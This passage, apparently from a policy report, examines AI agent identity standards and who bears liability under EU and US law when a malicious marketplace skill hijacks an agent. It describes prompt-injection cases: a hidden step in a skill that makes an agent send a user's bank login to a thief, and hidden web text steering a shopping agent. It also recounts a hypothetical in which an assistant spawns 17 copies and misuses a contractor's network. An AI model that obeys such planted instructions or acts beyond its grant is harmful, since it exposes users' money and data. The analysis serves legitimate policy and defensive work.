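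The proposals can work together. The shop could use Web Bot Auth to recognise Dealfinder, a signed grant to confirm Rosa's permission and a payment network to enforce her limit. The shop would then have to support three systems for one sale, so small shops will probably rely on whatever their payment company offers.

### Where official work stands

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), NIST asked companies whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

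In an August blog post, NIST recommended that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system operating it. For agents inside a company, NIST considers OAuth and SPIFFE a good starting point. It considers consumers' agents harder because a business has little control over them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is working on credentials for these agents, but NIST says that work is still at an early stage. NIST also argues that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is easier.

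NIST followed this in October with a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). It also plans an online resource hub and further publications as part of the project. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project isn't intended to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, although later rounds might. The project should therefore help Dealfinder manage its own agents sooner than it helps the shop decide whether to trust one.

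The US government has the same problem with its own AI agents. In August, Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that includes them. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agencies did not yet share such a system, and that Cossa's office planned to begin trials in the autumn. Cossa was concerned that agents now receive everything they need to work independently, after security staff had spent years restricting access.

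Otsuka and colleagues found that commercial products for agent identity use incompatible credential formats, and that no single standard covers an agent's identity from enrolment to retirement.

### Surveillance, and credentials that reveal one fact

Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, told NIST that every agent action should be traceable to the verified person or organisation that authorised it. If every website traced agents itself, Rosa would lose a good deal of privacy. Her assistant might visit 20 shops to compare prices, and each could record her name, even if she bought from only one. A medical site could also record her name if the same assistant looked up a symptom for her.

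One reply is that an action can be traceable without every website knowing who is behind it. In the grinder example, the shop learns from the bank's credential only that the key belongs to a customer. The bank knows which customer, and a court could order it to name them. This protects Rosa's privacy from the shops but not from her bank, which could learn where she shops if the shops contact it to check whether her credential has been cancelled.

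Another reply is selective disclosure, which lets Rosa prove one fact and hide the rest. Suppose the bank's credential covers her name, address, date of birth and the fact that she is over 18. The bank adds a different random number to each fact, hashes each result and signs the list of hashes. To buy wine, Rosa's agent shows the shop the signed list, the statement "over 18" and its random number. The shop hashes the statement and number together and finds the result on the list. The other hashes reveal nothing useful, because the random numbers prevent the shop from finding, say, Rosa's date of birth by hashing every possible date until one matches.

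The signed list is the same each time, so two shops that compare records can tell that they served the same customer. The bank can prevent that by issuing a batch of single-use credentials. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that Rosa has a valid credential without revealing the signature. If the shops need her address for delivery, they can still use it to match their records.

Stronger privacy also makes bans harder to enforce, because a shop that can't link two visits can't recognise a returning cheat. Friedman and Resnick's permanent pseudonyms are a reasonable compromise. A shop could ban a cheat without learning their name, and each shop would know the same person by a different pseudonym.

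### Who gets left out, and who decides

People who run an agent such as OpenClaw on their own laptop may have no company to register it with a payment network and no secure chip to protect its keys. If shops accept only registered agents, these users will have to switch to a large provider's agent or shop without one.

As a remedy, *Agent Identity Registry* (2026) proposes letting agents without security hardware enrol at a lower trust level and build a reputation. Agents with the hardware would get the highest level. The document is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, so it doesn't represent the IETF's view. The lower level would be of little use if most shops refused it. A fairer policy would be for shops to let any agent browse and require stronger proof only when it wants to pay.

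Whoever issues credentials can also refuse or withdraw them. A payment network could cut Dealfinder off from thousands of shops at once. With Web Bot Auth, any domain owner can issue credentials by publishing a key, but many websites let a security company such as Cloudflare decide which visitors to admit.

Under the same Internet-Draft, several registrars would compete, so that no single organisation controls who gets an identity. However, a registrar may attract customers by vetting them less strictly. Browser makers have dealt with a similar problem by rejecting careless certificate authorities, including the Dutch company DigiNotar in 2011. That worked, but it left browser makers with the power to decide which authorities to trust.

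Decentralised identifiers only partly solve this. Nobody can take away an identifier that Dealfinder created for itself, but the shop still chooses whose credentials to accept. If every shop requires a credential from the same two payment networks, those networks decide which agents can trade.

### When a correctly identified agent misbehaves

An agent with a verified identity can still misrepresent its abilities. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave, which found that a malicious agent could win tasks by exaggerating its abilities in its agent card, without faking its identity. Under AgentDID, an agent therefore also provides evidence of its current state, such as its workload, before another agent relies on it.

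The company that runs an agent can cheat too. Grigor and colleagues point out that it can swap the model, alter the output or write the answer itself, and they cite reports of developers who posed as their own agents for financial gain. An ordinary signature wouldn't reveal this, because the company usually controls the agent's key.

The VET system publishes a description of how an agent should work and attaches evidence to each output. For example, a third party can help certify that an answer came from the stated model provider, while the company running the agent keeps its access key and private prompts hidden. This typically took less than three times as long as a direct request. The delay would hardly matter to an agent buying a grinder, but it might to one that trades shares by the second. The company can still suppress answers it dislikes, so a trading agent's owner could publish only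 the trades that made money.

The signed statements also don't show that the agent's choice is sensible. If hidden text on a web page misleads Dealfinder's agent into judging a poor $349 grinder the best one available, the order is within Rosa's limits and the shop will accept it. Afterwards, the statements can still show Rosa which company's agent placed the order and what it had permission to buy, so she knows whom to complain to. If she had shared her password instead, the shop's records would make it look as if she chose the grinder herself.

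## Who is liable under current law

Signed statements can show Rosa which company to complain to, but not whether it owes her anything. Suppose she pays Larkfield to prepare her personal tax return and gives its agent her bank login so it can read her account statements. The agent installs receipt-sorter, a free skill from a marketplace. A hidden step in the skill makes the agent send the login to a stranger, who takes €9,000 from her savings, or $9,000 if she lives in the United States.

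Rosa could consider suing six parties:

- the skill's author, for planting the hidden step or for carelessness that let someone else plant it;
- the marketplace that offered the skill;
- a certifier whose mark appeared on the skill's page;
- the company that makes the agent program;
- the company that makes the language model, which followed the hidden step;
- Larkfield, which put the agent to work on her accounts.

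An author who planted the step on purpose owes Rosa her money almost anywhere. But a criminal like the person behind hightower6eu may be impossible to find, so Rosa's chances of getting it back depend mostly on the other five.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were careful. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but a correction in May 2026 included products released on that day. Older products stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially changes a product counts as a new release. A skill that was harmless in March 2026 but made malicious by an update in January 2027 could therefore fall under the new law.

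Each EU country has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no visible progress. Germany has since passed its law and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adoption in late summer, so they may have passed their laws by now. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. If a country is late, Rosa generally can't use the directive directly against a private company. She has to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

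### Is a skill a product?

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. It excludes information, such as the content of an e-book or "the mere source code of software". Any scripts in receipt-sorter are probably software. But if the hidden step is an English sentence in SKILL.md, the author's lawyer could compare it to bad advice in a book.

Rosa's lawyer would reply that the directive covers software because it can cause damage "through its execution", and that an agent executes the sentence. That seems the better argument, since the sentence exists to make a machine act. But no court has yet applied the new rules, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that judges will have to work out when a software fault justifies a claim at all.

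The directive exempts free and open-source software from liability only if its supplier isn't acting commercially. A student who shares a skill as a hobby is exempt, but a company that gives one away to attract customers probably isn't. Supplying software in exchange for personal data also counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

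If a company builds a hobbyist's open-source skill into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the skill's defects.

### The companies around the skill

The agent company is liable for receipt-sorter if it built the skill into its product or consented to someone else doing so. The directive's introduction gives the example of a television sold as including a video app. The television's maker is liable for the app even if the buyer has to download it from another company's site. But a company doesn't consent just by making it technically possible to add a component or by recommending certain brands.

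An agent company that advertises receipt-sorter as a feature would therefore be liable for it, but one whose program accepts any folder of instructions would not. A company whose agent has a built-in search of one marketplace is an intermediate case.

Rosa could also argue that the agent itself was defective. Courts must consider the other products that people can be expected to use with it, and people use agents with skills. An agent that follows instructions in a text file to give away a bank login may be less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The thief's part in the harm wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, although Rosa's own negligence could.

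The model company is liable if a defect in its model made the agent defective. It can defend itself by proving that the agent's design was at fault, for instance because the agent company gave the model access to passwords it didn't need.

Larkfield counts as a manufacturer if it sells the agent under its own name or substantially modifies it and then supplies it to customers. If Larkfield only uses another company's agent to do its own work, it probably isn't a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the similar example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT and remains responsible for mistakes under the older rules. The directive's list of liable parties doesn't include certifiers.

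A marketplace that only brings traders and consumers together is liable if all of these conditions hold:

1. Consumers can make contracts with traders on it.
2. It presents the skill in a way that would make an average consumer think that the marketplace, or someone under its control, supplied it.
3. Rosa asks who is responsible, and within a month it fails to name a responsible company in the EU or whoever supplied it with the skill.

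If the marketplace supplies skills itself as part of its business, it may instead count as a distributor, and then only the third condition matters. ClawHub stores the files and delivers them to users, so Rosa could argue that it is a distributor. Marketplaces that keep good records of their publishers face much less risk of liability under either rule. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) explains that Denmark's draft goes further and would make a distributor pay unless it could prove that it wasn't at fault.

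Rosa would normally have to prove the defect and its link to her loss. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

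### The losses that count

Even so, the directive would probably give Rosa nothing, because it doesn't cover the kind of harm she suffered.

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the property is only for work |
| Deleted or corrupted private files | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
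| Deleted or corrupted files used for work | No, even if their use is partly private |
| Leaked data | No |
| Money taken from an account | No |

If receipt-sorter had deleted her family photos, she could claim the cost of recovering them, whatever the amount. For a leak or a theft, she would have to rely on other laws. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same gap for companies that sell agents. It adds that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses.

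Her best claim in the EU is probably under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 82 lets people claim compensation for financial loss and distress caused by a breach of the regulation, including its security rules. Larkfield decided how to handle her login, so it would have to prove that its security was adequate. Installing an unreviewed skill on an agent that held her bank details would be hard to defend. She could also sue Larkfield for breaking its contract with her.

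In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence easier to prove in cases involving AI. By October 2026 there were new calls for such a law, which Jahangir (2026) discussed with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing the rules back.

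### Reporting flaws and identifying traders

Two other EU laws impose duties before anyone sues. The first is the Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), which sets security rules for software and hardware. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Most of its other duties start in December 2027, including secure design, security updates and checks on components from other suppliers.

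Suppose a thief uses Larkfield's account to publish a malicious version of a paid tool. Under the EU rules described in The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), Larkfield would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. For a vulnerability that attackers are already using, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

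The Act may not cover skills that contain only text, because it defines software as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act’s obligations for open source software* interprets this broadly, as any code that gives a computer instructions. It remains unclear whether an English instruction to an agent is "code".

Open-source stewards have lighter duties than manufacturers. A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. It must have a documented security policy and encourage developers to report vulnerabilities, according to Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). Stewards must also cooperate with regulators, but they don't face fines under the Act.

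The Act gives Rosa no right to compensation, but it could help someone with a claim under the Product Liability Directive. Under that directive, a product is presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the person suffered.

Under Article 30 of the Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, a marketplace where consumers buy from traders must collect each trader's name, address, contact details and proof of identity. It must make its best efforts to check this information, and it must show buyers the main details. Marketplaces run by small companies are exempt. In February 2025 Apple removed apps from its EU stores if their developers hadn't declared whether they were traders. The duty doesn't cover hobbyists, so a criminal can avoid the checks by posing as one.

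The same Act protects a site from liability for other people's material it stores, as long as the site doesn't know the material is illegal and acts quickly once it learns. User reports therefore have legal consequences. If somebody reports receipt-sorter and the marketplace leaves it online for three more weeks, people who install it during those weeks have a stronger claim than Rosa, who installed it before the report.

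### Section 230

American marketplaces have broader protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have used it to block most claims that a site should have screened or removed harmful content, even when the site had been warned about it.

*Diep v. Apple* is close to Rosa's case. The plaintiff lost cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app from the App Store. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 blocked claims that Apple had failed to screen the app out. Section 230 didn't block claims based on Apple's own assurances that the store was safe, but those claims failed because the complaint wasn't specific enough.

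A marketplace's "Pass" or "Verified" label is also the marketplace's own statement. If ClawHub had shown a pass that no scan had produced, Section 230 would probably not protect ClawHub from liability for that label. Rosa would have much less to sue over if the label accurately reported that a scanner found nothing.

The law on rankings is less settled. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit ruled that an algorithm's recommendations can be the platform's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. The next year, in *M.P. v. Meta*, the Fourth Circuit was more protective of platforms. A marketplace that promoted receipt-sorter to the top of its list would therefore face more risk in Pennsylvania than in Maryland.

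### Amazon and other people's goods

Courts have also disagreed about whether a marketplace counts as the seller of a defective product. The leading cases concern goods that outside sellers offered on Amazon.

| Case | Product | Result for Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf*, Third Circuit, 2019 | Dog leash | A seller under Pennsylvania law; the full court later set the ruling aside, and the case settled |
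| *Erie Insurance*, Fourth Circuit, 2019 | Headlamp | Not a seller under Maryland law |
| *Bolger*, California appeal court, 2020 | Laptop battery | Can be strictly liable |
| *Stiner*, Ohio Supreme Court, 2020 | Caffeine powder | Not a supplier |
| *Loomis*, California appeal court, 2021 | Hoverboard | Can be strictly liable, even though the outside seller shipped it |
| *McMillan*, Texas Supreme Court, 2021 | Remote control with a small battery | Not a seller |

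The California courts considered Amazon's control over the sale, including its contact with the buyer and handling of the payment. In the Maryland and Texas cases, the courts asked mainly whether Amazon had ever owned the goods. A skill marketplace resembles Amazon in the California cases because it controls the skill's page, delivery and ranking. But it never owns the skill, and if the skill is free, there is no sale to control.

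In July 2024 the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission ruled that Amazon was a distributor of more than 400,000 items it had stored and shipped for other sellers. The items included faulty carbon monoxide detectors and flammable children's sleepwear. In January 2025 the agency ordered Amazon to notify buyers and offer refunds, and Amazon sued in March to overturn the order. The ruling concerns recalls of physical goods, so it gives Rosa no claim, but it shows that an agency can order a company to run a recall even if the company is not the legal seller.

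### US law on AI products and agents

American courts have often been reluctant to call software a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a Florida federal judge let a mother proceed with product liability claims over a chatbot after her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed the claim against Google as a component supplier to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

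The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, already prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under that law, Larkfield couldn't blame the agent's independent choice of skill, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care or that the thief was responsible.

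Rosa's main problem is still the economic loss rule. Under this rule, most states don't let people use product liability law to recover purely financial losses, and many restrict negligence claims in the same way. There are exceptions for fraud and for some professional services. The professional services exception might cover Larkfield's tax work, but a claim against the agent company would be harder.

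### When a certifier has to pay

The best-known case concerns the French company PIP, which filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel until regulators stopped it in 2010. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. The certifier visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected the business records or had the implants examined.

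In *Schmitt* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier of medical devices had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or read business records. But once there were signs that a device might break the rules, the certifier had to take all the steps necessary to investigate. The court left compensation to national law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that year, but in another case in 2020 it accepted that a negligent certifier could in principle owe patients damages. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

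These cases help Rosa less than they might seem to, because the implant rules gave TÜV Rheinland public duties meant to protect patients, and the women had suffered physical harm. No such law applies to a voluntary mark on a skill. Rosa would have a stronger case if the certifier had ignored a warning about receipt-sorter or claimed to have run a test it never ran.

US courts draw a similar line between injury and lost money. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its seal on them. But in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's highest court held that outsiders such as investors could sue an auditor over a careless misstatement only if they belonged to a group the auditor meant to influence. A mark displayed to everyone who visits a marketplace might meet that test more easily than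 a report written for a few banks.

### What disclaimers can do

Nearly every company in this chain uses contract terms to limit its liability. The MIT licence, common for open-source code, supplies the software "as is" and excludes the author's liability. OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. Marketplaces often require publishers to cover any claims against the marketplace, but this protection is worth little if the publisher is dishonest and anonymous.

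These terms normally bind only the people who agreed to them. Rosa never opened an account with the marketplace or the model company, so their liability caps don't limit her claims, but they do limit Larkfield's. If Larkfield pays Rosa $9,000 and then tries to recover the money from a supplier with a $100 cap, it could lose $8,900.

An agent may also agree to terms that its user never reads. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed what it did. If Larkfield's agent accepted the marketplace's terms when it installed receipt-sorter, Larkfield is probably bound by them.

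A warning can also affect people who never agreed to a contract. Someone who has read Anthropic's warning about its Verified label can't easily claim to have relied on the label as a security audit.

In the EU, no contract can reduce what an injured person may claim under the Product Liability Directive, and consumers can challenge unfair terms in other contracts. US courts enforce liability caps more readily, especially between businesses, but usually not for fraud and, in many states, not for gross negligence.

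### Who probably pays Rosa

Rosa should start with her bank, although it did nothing wrong. EU payment rules require a bank to refund a transfer the customer didn't authorise, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The bank may argue that giving her login to an agent was grossly negligent. In the United States, Regulation E limits a consumer's loss to $50 if she reports a stolen login within two business days, and carelessness doesn't raise the limit. But if she gave someone the login, that person's transfers count as authorised until she tells the bank they no longer are. Rosa would argue that she gave it to Larkfield, not to the thief. That argument would fail if the agent had sent the money itself. Business accounts have weaker protection in both systems.

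If the bank refuses, these are her prospects against the six parties:

| Party | In the EU | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Owes everything if dishonest; a careless hobbyist probably owes little | Much the same |
| Marketplace | Probably nothing, unless it ignored a report | Probably nothing, because of Section 230 |
| Certifier | Probably nothing, unless it ignored warning signs | Only for a false or careless statement meant for people like Rosa |
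| Agent company | Probably nothing for stolen money | Probably nothing, because of the economic loss rule |
| Model company | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Larkfield | Probably liable under data protection law and its contract | Probably liable under its contract or for negligence, up to any valid cap |

If Larkfield is solvent, it is the most likely of the six to pay under both legal systems, because it took Rosa's money, held her login and let the agent install the skill. Her claim is stronger in the EU, where Larkfield has to prove that its security was adequate and would struggle to enforce a low liability cap against a consumer.

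## Who should bear the loss

Under current law, Rosa's loss probably falls on Larkfield, or on Rosa herself if Larkfield has no money. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) popularized the idea that a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, so that they have a reason to take the precaution.

A precaution is justified if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents (Shavell, 2000, *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*). Expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

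### A worked example

Suppose a component has a 3% chance of causing a $2 million loss, and the marketplace could cut that chance to 1% by spending $20,000 to inspect the component.

```
expected loss without the check    3% × $2,000,000 = $60,000
expected loss with the check       1% × $2,000,000 = $20,000
saving                                               $40,000
cost of the check                                    $20,000
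```

The check costs $20,000 and saves twice that, so somebody should make it. Suppose the law makes the author liable, but the author owns only $5,000. No court can collect more than that, so the check lowers the author's own expected loss from $150 to $50. The author gains at most $100 from the check and won't pay $20,000 for it.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that wrongdoers who can't pay for the harm they cause take too little care and do too many risky things. The author in the example will publish for any benefit above $150, even though the expected harm is $60,000.

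The liability rule affects how much an author must own before the check is worth its price. Under strict liability, authors pay for harm however careful they were, and the threshold is $1 million. Under a negligence rule, an author who makes the check owes nothing even if the component later does harm. The check then removes the whole 3% risk of having to pay, so the threshold falls to about $667,000. Few people who publish skills have either amount.

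The check is harder to justify if it can reject good components. Suppose it has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a component worth $250,000 to its users. That adds an expected cost of $25,000, which brings the total to $45,000, more than the check saves. If the component is worth $150,000, the total is $35,000 and the check is still justified. A marketplace that pays for harm but loses nothing by rejecting a useful component would run the check in both cases.

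A non-profit registry with no revenue and $50,000 in the bank has the same problem as the author. It would gain only $1,000 from the check, and it might close rather than risk everything it has. If 200 businesses share the risk equally, they could fund the check for $100 each and save $200 each in expected losses, but each would prefer to let the other 199 pay.

### When to make a gatekeeper pay

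A gatekeeper is a party that can block a harmful transaction by refusing to take part. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should make such a party liable for misconduct it didn't commit. The article's answer has four conditions:

1. Ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoers.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop them.
3. It can stop them reliably, even if they look for another route.
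4. The law can get it to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Skill marketplaces meet the first condition, because uploaders can stay anonymous. They partly meet the second. Marketplaces want users to trust them, but ClawHub added automated scanning only after ClawHavoc. They meet the third least well, since people can copy a skill from any website. A phone app store comes much closer to meeting it.

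The fourth depends on the precaution. Scanning all of ClawHub with skill-vetter would cost about $100, while checking every skill there at $20,000 each would cost $1.7 billion. The expensive check makes sense only for components that many people use for valuable work.

US law already relies on gatekeepers in other fields. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) describes environmental, employment and consumer protection rules that make large companies police third parties and hold them responsible if they fail to. To meet these duties, companies reserve the right to inspect the third parties and punish those that break the rules. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* argues that this helps regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a poor design would create "unaccountable authority". *Beware of the Watchdog* questions whether it is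 fair to pursue intermediaries instead of the main wrongdoers. That objection is weaker when the intermediary is a marketplace that takes a commission on the skill.

### Authors

Authors know their components best, and a dishonest author could have prevented the harm without spending anything, so making that author pay for the loss is easy to defend. Prison can also deter people who have no money to lose, if the police can find them.

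A hobbyist who makes an honest mistake is a harder case. Other people get most of the benefit from a free skill, so an author who had to pay the full cost of every accident would have good reason to stop publishing, while criminals would carry on under false names. It therefore makes sense to hold authors liable for deliberate harm, and to expect ordinary care mainly from those who publish as a business.

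### Marketplaces and free registries

A marketplace can check a component once for everyone. If each of the 200 businesses in the example made the $20,000 check itself, together they would spend $4 million to save $40,000. A marketplace can also hide a bad component from all its users at once.

The main worry is that liability would close free registries. The MCP Registry's small team earns nothing from listing servers. If it faced a $2 million claim for each harmful server, shutting down would be the safest choice. Publishers would then depend on stores run by a few rich companies, and agents would find other components through web searches, with no central place to report or remove harmful ones.

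The best reply is that duties can grow with an operator's revenue and control. One possible scale would be:

| Operator | Duties |
|---|---|
| Volunteer registry that stores no files | Check names, keep records, act on reports |
| Free marketplace that hosts files | The same, plus scan every version and warn users about recalls |
| Marketplace that sells components or installs them automatically | The same, plus have people review the most-used ones, and compensate users if it neglects a duty |

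The scale should use the revenue of the operator's whole corporate group. Otherwise a large company could run a free marketplace to attract customers and claim that the marketplace earns nothing. Tying duties to control might also discourage an operator from building a useful recall system if having one brought new obligations.

### Agent companies

The company that makes the agent program can protect people from components it has never seen. For example, it could make the agent ask before sending a password to a new address, which might have saved Rosa's money. If a $1 million change to the program cut the risk by one percentage point for 1,000 components like the one in the example, it would prevent $20 million in expected losses.

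*Agents of Chaos (2026)* summarises legal scholars' arguments for holding AI developers liable. Courts could treat an unsafe design as a product defect, or make a company give up profits it earned unjustly at other people's expense. Either would give companies a financial reason to design safer products.

However, a company that had to pay for every bad skill might allow only skills from its own store. Users would then face fees and restrictions like those of phone app stores. Volunteers who maintain a free agent program might also quit.

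*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a narrower rule, under which the agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the user's permission, missing logs, and failures to honor a cancelled permission. This seems reasonable, since the provider controls all three. The rule doesn't settle Rosa's case, because Larkfield had given the agent broad permission.

### Businesses and users

Larkfield decided to give an agent its customers' bank logins and let it install unreviewed skills. It could have turned off automatic installation with almost no trouble. *AI Agents and the Law (2025)* adds a broader reason to hold the business liable. If companies could keep the gains from their agents' deals and refuse the losses, other people would stop dealing with agents.

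Larkfield can't inspect the code on a remote server, though, and a small firm may be unable to pay for a large loss. Making it liable for everything would also favour large competitors that can afford their own security teams.

Full compensation would give users less reason to be careful, so someone who overrides a clear warning should bear at least part of the loss. *Delegation Rights* limits the account holder's responsibility to cases like that and to deliberate misuse. Rosa did neither, never saw receipt-sorter and had no practical way to check it. A $9,000 loss would probably hurt her more than it would hurt most companies in the chain.

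Since different parties can take different precautions cheaply, no single party should bear every loss. It would be simplest for victims if the business they dealt with paid first. Larkfield could then recover the money from a marketplace or agent company that had neglected its own duty. For this to work, the law would have to restrict liability caps between businesses.

### A legal shell for the agent

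Sometimes a victim can't tell whom to sue. *Operational Agency (2026)* describes platforms where an agent picks up strategies from thousands of others, so the harm it does may not trace back to any one person's choices.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story in which a user lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents based on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

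Their remedy is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that AI agents run and humans own. It could hold money, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate. A public registry would list the A-corp's owners and the keys needed to check the certificate. The agent in charge could give helpers narrower permissions, as Rosa's assistant did with Dealfinder.

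Suppose an unknown agent books Rosa's whole café for a party and nobody comes. If the booking carried an A-corp's certificate, Rosa could sue the A-corp and collect from its assets. The A-corp couldn't avoid liability by blaming a helper agent, because the law would treat every certified action as the A-corp's own. An A-corp would be less help with her stolen savings, because she already knows that Larkfield ran the agent, and the thief's computer wouldn't have checked for a certificate.

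The owners would normally lose only what they had put into the company, so an A-corp with $5,000 would have the same weak incentives as the author in the worked example. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or hides fraud, and that lawmakers could remove the limit on owners' liability if experience shows they should. Requiring a minimum of assets or insurance would spare victims a second legal battle against the owners.

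The proposal is also meant to influence the agents. An agent needs money and computing power to reach its goal, whatever that goal is. It should therefore avoid acts that would make the A-corp lose its assets, and share control only with agents that have similar goals. Arbel and colleagues say this requires only goal-directed behaviour, not feelings or fear. But a hidden instruction can mislead even an agent with a strong incentive to protect its assets, so these incentives would do little against malicious skills.

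Critics want humans and companies to remain responsible. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also fears they would move to countries with lax rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could deny unregistered agents access to US markets and computing power. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue that existing technical and commercial controls already restrain agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* starts from the position that an agent cannot owe a duty, so the law has to place that duty on someone else, such as the business that uses the agent.

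People with something to hide wouldn't register voluntarily, so Arbel and colleagues would eventually require registration for agents that act in public, and require businesses to check that agents are registered. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare. For harm from skills and tools, most of the benefit would come from the register of owners, which a country could create without letting agents run companies.

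### Insurance

Insurance can pay victims when the wrongdoer can't, but the people least able to pay have little reason to buy it. If the author with $5,000 bought $2 million of cover, 99.75% of the premium would go toward losses that no court could make the author pay.

The law could make insurance compulsory. If premiums equalled the expected loss, insuring the component would cost $60,000 without the check and $20,000 with it, and the $40,000 discount would make the check worth buying. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether anyone had made the check, the premium would be the same either way, and a fully insured owner would have no financial reason to make it. Shavell (2005) reaches this conclusion for compulsory insurance in general in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. A hobbyist couldn't afford either premium, so the requirement suits companies better than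 people who publish free skills.

In practice, insurers have spent much of 2026 reducing their cover. General business policies used to pay for some AI losses because nothing in them mentioned AI. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, that is ending. In January, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three:

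| Form | What it excludes when generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work |

Jergler quotes a lawyer who had seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. The first form defines generative AI broadly enough to include most agents, and Lyons expects disputes over which losses "arise out of" it. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions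 in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. In Lyons's example, a faulty AI vision system approves an entire production run, and that one error leads to thousands of identical claims. A bad update to a popular skill could multiply claims in the same way.

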